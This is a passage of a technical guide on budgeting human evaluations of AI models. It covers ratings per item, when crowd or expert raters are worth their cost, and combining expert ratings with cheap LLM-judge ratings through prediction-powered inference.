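These figures matter when the requester needs a reliable score for each item, such as when deciding which answers to remove from a product. Three ratings per item, a common choice, give a fairly unreliable score unless agreement is high. But if the requester only wants to rank models, the average over all items can be reliable even when no single item's score is. Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of ratings, giving each rater different documents always gave more statistical power than having several raters judge the same ones.

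### The case for one rating per item

The largest test of this advice comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators. The raters marked errors in translations of 181 documents into German and Chinese by up to 15 systems, counting one human translation in each language as a system. A formula turned the marked errors into a score for each segment, usually a sentence. Three people rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

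They measured how often a repeated study would support the first study's conclusions. A repeat counted as a success only if every significant difference in the first study pointed the same way in the second. This test is strict, because a single reversal among dozens of pairs of systems counts as a failure.

For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater also roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning translations without restrictions. This evens out differences in strictness between raters, and it means that a rater who dislikes a certain style in legal texts judges every system's translation of the same legal text.

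Riley and colleagues also tried to correct for raters' strictness afterwards, by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. This helped most when the original design was poor. They also recommend equal workloads, but the evidence was mixed, because very uneven workloads gave more stable rankings for Chinese.

These results may not carry over to untrained crowd raters, who make more random errors and have less consistent standards. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per translation and studied only the stability of rankings, so they couldn't test whether ten ratings would reveal anything that one or two would not.

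Theory also supports spreading ratings over many items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that a requester using noisy labels to find the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers does best by collecting one label each for as many examples as possible. Taking a majority vote over repeated labels makes each example's label more accurate, but this gain is smaller than the loss from covering fewer examples. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the result requires a sufficiently large budget and particular assumptions about the comparison.

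### The case for more than ten

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that reliably comparing two models usually takes more than ten ratings per item, though often no more than about 1,000 ratings in total.

Their evidence comes from simulations based on five sets of human labels for comments, tweets and chatbot conversations. For each item, the simulator draws a split of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and then draws K human labels from that split. Model A's K answers are drawn from the same split, so they differ from the human labels only by chance. Model B's answers come from a split mixed with random noise. The researchers then looked for the fewest labels needed to show that A was better than B.

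The answer depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the most common human label. Total variation compares how often models and people give each answer. If 70% of people label a comment "toxic", a model that answers "toxic" 95% of the time scores worse than one that does so 70% of the time. The table shows results with 30% noise.

| Labels | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
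|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness of comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best in four of the five cases, much as Riley and colleagues would predict. Korn and Welty, who worked on the simulations, draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). They recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority, and more raters for measuring the range of opinion.

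### An average ranking or the spread of opinion

The two goals need different designs. For example, raters might call each of model A's answers safe 55% of the time, while half of model B's answers seem safe to 95% of raters and the other half to only 15%. Both models average 55%, so collecting one rating per answer wouldn't reveal the difference, however many answers the study covered. With ten ratings per answer, A's answers would mostly get between four and seven "safe" votes, while B's would mostly get either nine or more, or three or fewer. The difference matters to developers because B's bad answers are much easier to identify and fix.

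Measuring opinion on a single item takes many ratings for the same reason that comparing two models does. Telling a 60–40 split from an even one takes about 263 ratings. With five ratings, the standard error of each side's share is about 22 percentage points.

Most of the conflict disappears once the requester has chosen a goal. One rating per item is usually best for an average ranking, unless items are expensive. Measuring the spread of opinion requires more than one rating per item, and even ten may be too few.

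The higher figures from Pandita and colleagues still need caution. At 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments, and the last row of the table implies a single tweet. The simulation can work with so few items because model B is noisy on every one. A real model may fail on one prompt in fifty, and a test with eight prompts would probably miss the failure. The best number of labels per item also depends on the statistic. It was between one and eight when the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead of the smallest p-value.

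Another limit is that people in these datasets supplied the answer key and did not compare the models' outputs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) describes how to adapt a similar simulator to ratings of generated text but does not test the adapted version.

Homan and colleagues studied numerical ratings and found that even five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. When they scored models by their average distance from the mean human rating, they needed at least 25 ratings for each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 in total. Those would cost about $14,000 even at the $0.57 per rating calculated earlier for a 30-second task. Their total is much higher than 1,000 partly because they simulated smaller differences between the models, so neither "about 1,000 ratings" nor 731 is a general rule.

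Their results also depended on how the models were scored. Scoring by average distance from human opinion favoured more ratings per item, while counting the items on which each model came closer to human opinion favoured more items. With counting, a small error in an item's average rating often doesn't change which model wins that item, so extra ratings add little.

### Keeping track of individual raters

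Both sets of simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, one rater judges many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings, first with raters drawn separately for each item and then with the same raters kept across the items they had judged together.

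For toxic comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping raters together raised the required budget two- to fivefold. With 30% noise, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for majority-vote accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for average distance from the human split. These multiples are rough because the researchers tried only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

In a simulation using safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people, the best number of ratings per conversation for average distance rose from 40 to 100. Every person selected in the simulation rated every conversation, so 100 ratings per conversation also meant 100 different raters in total. The result therefore supports using more people, but it doesn't show that they all need to judge the same items.

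The study's results also don't fully fit the simple rule about majority votes. On the chatbot conversations, accuracy worked best with 40 ratings per item under both methods, although one rating per item had worked best in the earlier simulation. The toxicity data had only five ratings per comment, so simulated studies with more than five had to reuse the same people's answers. These questions are hard to settle because few public datasets have both many ratings per item and a record of who gave them.

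### Improving the company's plan

The company in the first example planned to spend about $1,500 on five ratings for each of 100 comparisons. If five people judge all 100, and items and raters vary as assumed above, the study has 90% power only if B wins at least about 68% of the time, a margin of 0.18. Giving each of the five people 100 different comparisons would lower the required margin to 0.16. Hiring 17 people to judge 19 different comparisons each would lower it to 0.12 for about the same money, even though screening them would leave enough for only 323 ratings.

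The company could use about 30 of those ratings to have a second person judge some items. This would raise the standard error by only about 2% and give a rough estimate of agreement between raters. Because most items would have only one rating, a majority vote couldn't correct careless work, so the company would have to rely on attention checks and gold items.

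## When expert raters are worth their price

An expert rating can cost several times as much as a crowd rating, so the requester needs to know how many crowd ratings one expert rating replaces. The number depends on how often each kind of rater is right, and on whether the crowd's mistakes cancel out or all favour the same model.

### The break-even rule

Suppose model B gives the better answer on a share ½ + δ of items, and a rater picks the better answer with probability q. The rater votes for B when right about an item that B wins and when wrong about an item that B loses. The expected share of votes for B is therefore

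q(½ + δ) + (1 − q)(½ − δ) = ½ + (2q − 1)δ

Random mistakes shrink the margin from δ to (2q − 1)δ. A rater who is right 90% of the time preserves 80% of it, while one who is right 62% of the time preserves only 24%. The number of ratings needed to detect a margin grows with its inverse square, so it grows as 1/(2q − 1)². One expert rating is then worth

v = [(2q(expert) − 1) / (2q(crowd) − 1)]²

crowd ratings, and experts are the better buy if a usable rating from them costs less than v times as much.

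Krishna and colleagues measured accuracies of 62% for MTurk workers and 90% for professional writers, which give v = (0.80 / 0.24)² = 11. If B is truly better on 60% of items, the requester needs 411 ratings from the writers or 4,557 from the crowd. At the $2.99 calculated earlier for a six-minute comparison, the crowd ratings cost about $13,600. An expert who earns $90 an hour would cost $19.56 for the same comparison if the requester spreads $400 of screening over 100 ratings, so the expert ratings would cost about $8,000.

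The table shows how many crowd ratings one expert rating replaces at other levels of accuracy.

| Crowd accuracy | Experts right 80% of the time | Experts right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 36 | 64 |
| 60% | 9 | 16 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.8 |

An expert rating costs $19.56, about 6.5 times as much as a crowd rating at $2.99. Experts who are right 90% of the time are worth the higher price only if crowd raters are right less than about 66% of the time.

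The rule assumes that one answer really is better, that every rating covers a different item, that each group's accuracy is the same on every item, and that mistakes favour A as often as B. It also treats items as free. If they are expensive, experts become more attractive because the requester needs fewer items. The factor of 11 comes from a test with planted errors in summaries, so a requester should measure both groups' accuracy on gold items from the real task.

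Without gold items, agreement between raters is a rough substitute. Two raters who are each right with probability q and err independently agree with probability P = q² + (1 − q)², so 2P − 1 = (2q − 1)². If experts agree with each other on 71% of items and crowd raters on 55%, an expert rating is worth 0.42 / 0.10 = 4.2 crowd ratings.

This shortcut fails when raters make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, the MTurk workers in Krishna's test would have had a kappa of about 0.06, but they had 0.15. Some clauses may have been harder than others, or many workers may have shared a misconception. Either way, their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. Dividing the experts' kappa of 0.71 by the workers' 0.15 would put the value of an expert rating at 4.7 crowd ratings instead of 11.

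### When crowd errors favour one model

Suppose model A writes longer answers, and crowd raters like length. They pick the better answer 80% of the time when it comes from A, but only 50% of the time when it comes from B. If B is better on 60% of items, these raters are right 62% of the time overall. But they vote for B only 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of the time, so the worse model wins. A study with 183 ratings has a 90% chance of finding this false result statistically significant, and a study with 4,557 ratings is almost certain to do so.

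Even a slight bias toward one model can matter when two models are close in quality. Suppose model B is better on 56% of items and model A is better on the rest. If the crowd's accuracy on these two kinds of item averages 62%, A will wrongly win when accuracy is more than about three percentage points higher on the items where A is better. With an average accuracy of 90%, the difference would have to be nearly ten points.

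The break-even rule therefore understates the value of expert ratings whenever the crowd has a bias that experts don't share, because no number of crowd ratings can then replace an expert rating.

### Professional translators and the crowd

The most detailed comparison comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had news translations from a 2020 competition rated again, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, of which people wrote three for English to German and two for Chinese to English.

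Crowd raters scored each translation once on a scale from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and each translation received three of their ratings. A separate group of six professionals marked individual errors, with a penalty of five points for each major error and usually one point for each minor error.

With both methods, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh. For German, one of the human translations was a deliberate paraphrase, with different words and sentence structures. Professionals ranked it third, while the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. This shared bias favours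 machines over good human translators.

The crowd did much better at comparing machine systems with each other. It ranked the seven German systems in the same order as the professionals, except for two adjacent systems that the professionals had scored only 0.02 points apart. Its ranking of the top six Chinese systems was quite different from the professionals' ranking, but the professionals had scored those six within 0.06 points of each other.

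Professionals also separated the seven German systems more clearly. Their average scores spanned 0.63 points, compared with 0.26 for the crowd. If individual scores were equally noisy in both groups, one professional rating would be as informative as about six crowd ratings for comparing these systems.

The competition's own results differed even more from the professionals' judgments. Its Chinese-to-English raters, also from a crowd, ranked a human translation last of the nine versions they scored, while professionals ranked it second. But the competition's raters compared each version with another English translation instead of the Chinese original, so their lack of expertise can't explain the whole difference.

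Even with professionals, the requester needs many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that error marking takes 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to produce a ranking that agrees with the full study's at an expected Kendall's τ of 0.9.

### English teachers and the crowd

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared MTurk workers with three English teachers. Both groups scored short stories that people and GPT-2, an early language model, had written from 200 prompts. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers were in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

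GPT-2 often wandered away from the prompt, so relevance should have been an easy test. The table shows the average scores.

| Raters and format | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 on three days | 3.44 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

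Crowd raters barely noticed the difference until they saw the two stories side by side. This gave them a standard of comparison and recovered about 60% of the gap that the teachers saw. The teachers could develop a standard as they worked because each rated all 400 stories, and they said this took them 10 to 20 stories. Most crowd raters rated only one or two.

Careless reading also contributed to the crowd's poor performance. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, which was less than the fastest teacher took.

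Teachers were surprisingly cheap. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 (24 cents per rating) from the crowd, $187.50 (31 cents) from these teachers and $262.50 (44 cents) from certified teachers on Upwork, who gave similar results. The prices were close because the teachers averaged only about $20 an hour, while the crowd's pay was based on an assumed $14 an hour.

If the teachers' larger gap is closer to the truth, the published averages and spreads allow a rough break-even calculation. The information in a rating grows with the square of the ratio of the gap to the spread of scores. By that measure, a teacher's relevance rating was worth about 20 crowd ratings when the crowd saw one story at a time, even on the days it did best, but only about two when it saw both stories side by side. Side-by-side crowd ratings cost about 21 cents per story. Teachers were therefore clearly better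 value than a crowd that saw one story at a time, but the Upwork teachers, at twice the crowd's price, would have roughly broken even with a crowd that saw both.

Karpinska and colleagues had the teachers rate the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so the order could have affected the scores. The teachers also had trouble with GPT-2's text. They spent 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story and 70 on each human one, partly because they looked for an author's intention in passages that had none.

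Some later researchers stopped using the crowd for such work. *RankGen* (2022), a project on ranking possible continuations of a text, hired people with experience in writing, teaching or editing through Upwork at $25 an hour, citing the poor quality of MTurk ratings. It budgeted $100 for 400 choices, or 36 seconds each. Each choice involved 340 to 450 words, which take about a minute and a half to read at normal speed, so raters who kept to the budgeted time had to skim and could make little use of their expertise.

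### Experts and the crowd on summaries

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five MTurk workers and three experts scored 1,600 news summaries by 16 models. The experts had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation. Both groups rated coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The average crowd and expert scores were almost uncorrelated.

Choosing the raters who agreed more with each other would have meant wrongly choosing the crowd, whose Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts' first round. The experts then saw each other's scores and reconsidered their largest disagreements, which raised their alpha to 0.71. Part of that increase came from correcting mistakes, but the revised scores were no longer independent because the experts had seen each other's answers.

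A correlation near zero shows that the groups judged different things, but not which group was right. Individual examples favour the experts. One summary was factually accurate but contained the words "camera camera camera". Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Crowd workers tended to give similar scores for all four qualities, as if they were rating one general impression.

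Researchers who test automatic scores on this dataset have often dropped the crowd ratings, as *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) did. But one study reviewed by Gehrmann and colleagues found crowd raters suitable for judging most qualities of a summary, and recommended experts only for judging usefulness and whether a summary repeats itself.

### What changed with stronger models

These comparisons involve models that are now obsolete, and crowd raters aren't necessarily more useful for judging better ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings of translations used older systems, whose mistakes may have been easier to see. As obvious errors disappear, raters have to judge subtler ones, which takes more knowledge of the subject.

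*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) repeated the comparison for literary writing with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models and professionally trained writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The raters were 28 people trained in creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated people from Prolific. They chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

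The study's odds ratios imply that the trained writers chose the AI passage for quality about a quarter of the time, while the Prolific raters chose it about 57% of the time. The writers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the Prolific raters. The writers tended to reject passages that detection software flagged as AI-written, and clichés explained some of that effect. The Prolific raters were much less bothered by these traits.

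The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works, which removed the clichés. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, the writers 58% of the time and the Prolific raters 70%. Whether a crowd can replace experts therefore depends on the outputs as well as the raters, and a result from last year's model may not hold for this year's.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a related analysis, found the same pattern with 28 expert and 131 lay raters. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the models received the extra training and AI writing in 62% afterwards, while lay raters consistently preferred AI. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares five earlier studies of creative writing. AI did better than people in the two studies with average readers and worse in the two with literary experts. However, the human writers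 ranged from average to famous, so the raters weren't the only difference between the studies.

Expertise also helped in a study of labelling emotional support, but only when the questions were clear. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a crowd and several language models answer 21 questions about supportive messages that people wrote in 200 conversations. Agreement among the experts had a median kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a message gave practical advice, but only 0.29 for whether it showed understanding of the other person's feelings. LLM judges came close to the experts' level and were more reliable than the crowd, so they may be a cheaper and better alternative to crowd raters.

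A requester who pays for expertise should test for it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), another labelling study, people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other Prolific workers 69.0%, so paying extra for the self-described experts would not have improved accuracy. Prolific's description of the expert category may not have made clear that it meant knowledge of linguistics. Local students with training in the language scored 80.8%, although English was their second language.

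### Physicians who grade medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is one of the largest collections of expert ratings of model outputs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 medical conversations and 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 does the routine scoring, and OpenAI checked its scores against physicians' ratings.

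*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed those ratings. In 60,896 judgments, 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, a rough calculation that pools all the criteria gives a kappa a little under 0.4, which is modest for physicians answering a yes/no question.

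Hiring different physicians probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Removing the ratings of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians cut the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

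Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when physicians rated cases in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had rated, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a requester can save money by hiring generalists.

Better information looks more promising, because the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked important context or had ambiguous wording. There was no such increase for questions to which medicine has no clear answer. Before paying for another physician, a requester could check whether the conversation contains enough information to judge the answer, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the total variation in disagreement.

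Doctors also disagree when they diagnose patients. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists agreed on 75% of breast biopsies but only 48% of borderline ones. HealthBench's physicians likewise agreed on very good and very bad answers and disagreed on those in between. This is partly unavoidable, because an answer counts as borderline only when raters have disagreed on it. All of these ratings came from physicians, so we can't tell from them how many more mistakes a crowd would have made.

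### Professional work in law, software and other fields

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations. Its experts averaged 14 years of experience, at employers including law firms, hospitals and software companies. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. A task could include dozens of reference files, and the finished work could be a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

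A comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, and Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86. Each model produced three attempts at every task, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, the comparisons come to about $170,000 per model and $1.2 million for all seven.

These totals are rough estimates. Experts worked faster once they knew a task, and they could rank several pieces of work at once, both of which could reduce the cost. But the $86 is based on median wages of about $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people with this much experience probably cost more. At $90 an hour, 109 minutes would cost $164 before any platform fee.

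Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If their errors were independent and one piece of work was always better, that implies an accuracy of about 82%. Under the break-even rule, a crowd rater earning $15 an hour and working at the same speed would have to pick the better work about 68% of the time to match the value for money of an expert earning $47 an hour, or 63% if the expert earns $90. Someone who can't tell whether a contract clause is enforceable might struggle to reach either figure.

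The blinding was imperfect. For instance, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts who dislike AI-written work could therefore have marked it down. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of the new ratings, these experts judged GPT-5's work to be better. In about 3%, they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

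Expert review of code takes similarly long. The engineers mentioned earlier, who compared plans and programs for testing AI agents, needed 68 minutes per case. Most of the cost of such tasks is reading time, which the requester would also have to pay crowd workers for. Experts at $90 an hour therefore cost six times as much as crowd workers at $15, however long the task takes.

### Disagreement and professional taste

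Experts can't make up for a badly defined question. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two careful raters judged whether later research had answered, partly addressed or ignored AI-generated scientific questions. Their agreement on 90 items was low, with a kappa of only 0.17. Mao attributes this to the categories rather than the raters, and recommends measuring agreement between people before using the same categories to test an LLM judge.

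Discussion resolves some disagreements. When two of the English teachers discussed 60 stories they had scored differently, one of them contradicted their own earlier score in about a fifth of cases. They reached a consensus on 80% of the stories and still differed on the rest because of how strictly they scored. The researchers left likability out of the discussion because they considered it too subjective. The teachers' alpha on that question had been slightly below zero.

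Experts are also scarce, and a small panel may not represent the profession. If experts' preferences vary as much as raters' did in the earlier example, detecting a margin of 0.06 takes at least 30 experts. Screening 30 experts at $400 each costs $12,000 before they rate anything, compared with $1,200 for 30 crowd raters.

Professional taste is harder to deal with, because experts share it and it biases their ratings when the requester wants to know what the public likes. In the literary study, the 28 trained writers preferred the human writing in the first set of passages, but general readers preferred the AI writing. A publisher who asked only the trained writers would have been wrong about what readers prefer. The trained writers had also written the human passages, though they never rated their own.

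For questions about ordinary users' preferences, a broad crowd is the right population, and low agreement among crowd raters is no reason to replace them with experts. The requester needs enough raters to measure a weak overall preference, or about 540 ratings for a 57–43 split. The raters should also resemble the product's users, and college-educated Prolific workers may not.

Many products need both lay and expert judgment. Patients can judge whether a medical answer is clear and considerate, but a physician has to check the dose. A single overall question mixes the two judgments, so a pleasant answer may win despite a dangerous mistake.

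### Price ratios for common tasks

The table gives estimates of the most a requester should be willing to pay for an expert rating, as a multiple of the price of a crowd rating. The figures for story relevance, German translations and summary errors come from the studies above, with the simplifications already described. The first row is based on assumed accuracies of 80% for the crowd and 90% for experts, and the row for specialist advice on 55% and 80%. "Any ratio" means that the crowd is biased toward the wrong winner, so more crowd ratings can't correct the result.

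| Task | Likely crowd error | Experts win below this price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting answers that are off-topic or garbled | Careless slips | 1.8 |
| Judging a story's relevance, with two stories side by side | Right preference, but weaker than the experts' | About 2 |
| Ranking machine translations against each other | Scores too close together | About 6 |
| Finding factual errors in a long summary | Missed errors | About 11 |
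| Judging a story's relevance, one story at a time | High scores for poor text | About 20 |
| Checking medical, legal or other specialist advice | Trust in fluent but wrong answers | 36, or any ratio if one model is more fluent |
| Comparing literal translations with freer ones | Shared preference for literal wording | Any ratio |
| Judging literary quality by professional standards | Tolerance of clichés | Any ratio |
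| Finding out what ordinary users prefer | None, if the raters resemble the users | Experts are the wrong raters |

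## Combining a few expensive ratings with many cheap ones

The break-even rule treats experts and the crowd as alternatives, but a requester can also use both. A cheap source, such as a crowd or an LLM judge, rates every item, and experts rate a random sample of them. The requester calculates the average difference between the cheap and expert ratings on that sample, then corrects the overall result by that amount.

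Without the correction, collecting more cheap ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. In the earlier example, the worse model won because the crowd preferred long answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that LLM judges have the same problem, since an uncorrected win rate measures how often the judge prefers a model, which can differ from how often people prefer it.

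### The prediction-powered estimate

Statisticians call the correction prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to model evaluation. Slightly rearranged, the estimate is

θ̂ = y(sample) + λ × [x(all) − x(sample)]

Here θ̂ estimates the average rating that experts would give all the items, y is the average expert rating, x is the average cheap rating, and λ is a weight that the requester chooses.

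Suppose an LLM judge picks B in 52% of 3,000 comparisons. Experts also rate a random sample of these, and on that sample the judge picks B 55% of the time and the experts pick it 62% of the time. The sample seems to favour B by three points compared with the full set, so the experts' 62% is probably a little high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − 3 = 59%. Adding the seven-point gap between experts and judge to the judge's overall 52% gives the same figure.

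The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts expert ratings from cheap ones. When both sets of ratings have the same variance, this slope equals their correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0.7, the estimate becomes 62 − 0.7 × 3 = 59.9%. Always using λ = 1 is risky because, when ρ is below 0.5, the estimate is less precise than one based on the expert ratings alone.

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

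σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of expert ratings, n is the number of items that experts rate and N is the number that the cheap source rates. When N is very large, the second term disappears and the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the expert sample alone. At ρ = 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so the requester needs about half as many expert ratings.

Cheap ratings also have to be cheap enough. If a cheap rating costs c and an expert rating costs C, the best mix of the two saves money only when

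c / C < [(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ]²

The second column of the table shows how often the two sources would agree on a choice between two answers if votes were evenly split.

| Correlation ρ | Agreement with experts | Expert ratings still needed, with unlimited cheap ratings | Highest worthwhile price of a cheap rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 91% | 2% of an expert rating |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
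| 0.7 | 85% | 51% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 19% | 39% |

Ratings from the crowd that liked long answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the truth. A sample of expert ratings would correct the crowd's bias, but crowd ratings would be worth buying only if each cost less than about 2% as much as an expert rating, and at the prices calculated earlier each costs 15% as much.

Disagreement among experts also limits the savings. Cheap ratings can predict only the part of an expert's rating that depends on the item, so ρ² can't be higher than the reliability of a single expert rating. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, which implies a reliability of about 0.42. Even a perfect judge would have saved at most 42% of the expert ratings. ρ can reach 0.7 only if experts agree on at least about 75% of comparisons.

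### The price of an LLM judge

LLM judges are now so cheap that their cost hardly matters in most campaigns. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues put the cost of labelling a text with ChatGPT at under $0.003. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested automatic graders on essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers from models. In several cases, the best grader matched or beat people without subject expertise at less than a thousandth of the cost. A thousandth of the $2.99 crowd comparison is about $0.003, in line with the 2023 figure.

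The human ratings in that comparison came from a small pilot, so the evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence for equal accuracy. Prices also vary with the task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) puts the cost of a complete ranking run with a leading model at about $0.42. It notes that the price ratio between cheap and expensive judges changes with prompt length, the amount of hidden reasoning and the vendor's latest prices.

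Dev and colleagues compared five ways to set up a grader, using five language models. Giving the model the whole rubric and asking for a score worked best, reducing the average error relative to expert grades by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Having a model refine the rubric, optimising the prompt with software, and splitting the rubric into separate criteria all did worse. Human raters, by contrast, were more consistent when they judged long summaries clause by clause, so a format that suits people may not suit an LLM judge. Dev and colleagues recommend using automatic graders to replace or supplement non-expert raters, but advise developers to check the graders against experts first.

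Requesters can also get more information from a judge by recording its probabilities instead of only its choices. A judge that gives B a 55% chance of being better and one that gives it 95% both choose B, but the second judgment is more informative about what experts are likely to think. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this on labelling tasks, not on judging model outputs, using three collections of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. After a prediction-powered correction, probabilities gave errors 3.4% to 20.8% smaller than single labels did. Matching that reduction with single labels would take roughly 7% to 59% more human labels. Without human labels to correct them, probabilities did better in only five of nine comparisons.

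### One campaign with and without cheap ratings

A company that wants to detect a margin of 0.10 in experts' preferences with 90% power needs 263 separate expert ratings, which cost $5,144 at the earlier price of $19.56 each. The table compares this with plans of equal precision, using a cautious price of one cent for each LLM rating.

| Plan | Expert ratings | Cheap ratings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
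| Experts only | 263 | None | $5,144 |
| Experts and crowd, ρ = 0.7 | 186 | 465 | $5,029 |
| Experts and crowd, ρ = 0.9 | 91 | 477 | $3,206 |
| Experts and LLM judge, ρ = 0.5 | 202 | 3,000 | $3,981 |
| Experts and LLM judge, ρ = 0.7 | 141 | 3,000 | $2,788 |

When ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the experts', using an LLM judge saves 46% and using a crowd saves 2%. Even a mediocre LLM judge saves more than a fairly good crowd. A crowd is worth paying for only if its ratings track the experts' very closely, as they might on simple factual checks.

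The table treats prompts and model outputs as free. If the company has only 500 prompts, the plan with an LLM judge at ρ = 0.7 needs 181 expert ratings instead of 141. Cheap ratings also don't reduce the error from using too few experts, so the company shouldn't give all 141 comparisons to two people.

### How many human reviews to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a planning rule. If an evaluation would need n* human ratings without a judge, then with N ratings from the judge it needs

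n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70 (a correlation of about 0.84). The requester needs 65 human ratings with 2,000 LLM ratings, or 93 with 400. The number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), or 60 here, however many items the LLM judge rates. Extra LLM ratings barely help if the judge is poor. If n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the LLM ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings only from 95 to 92.

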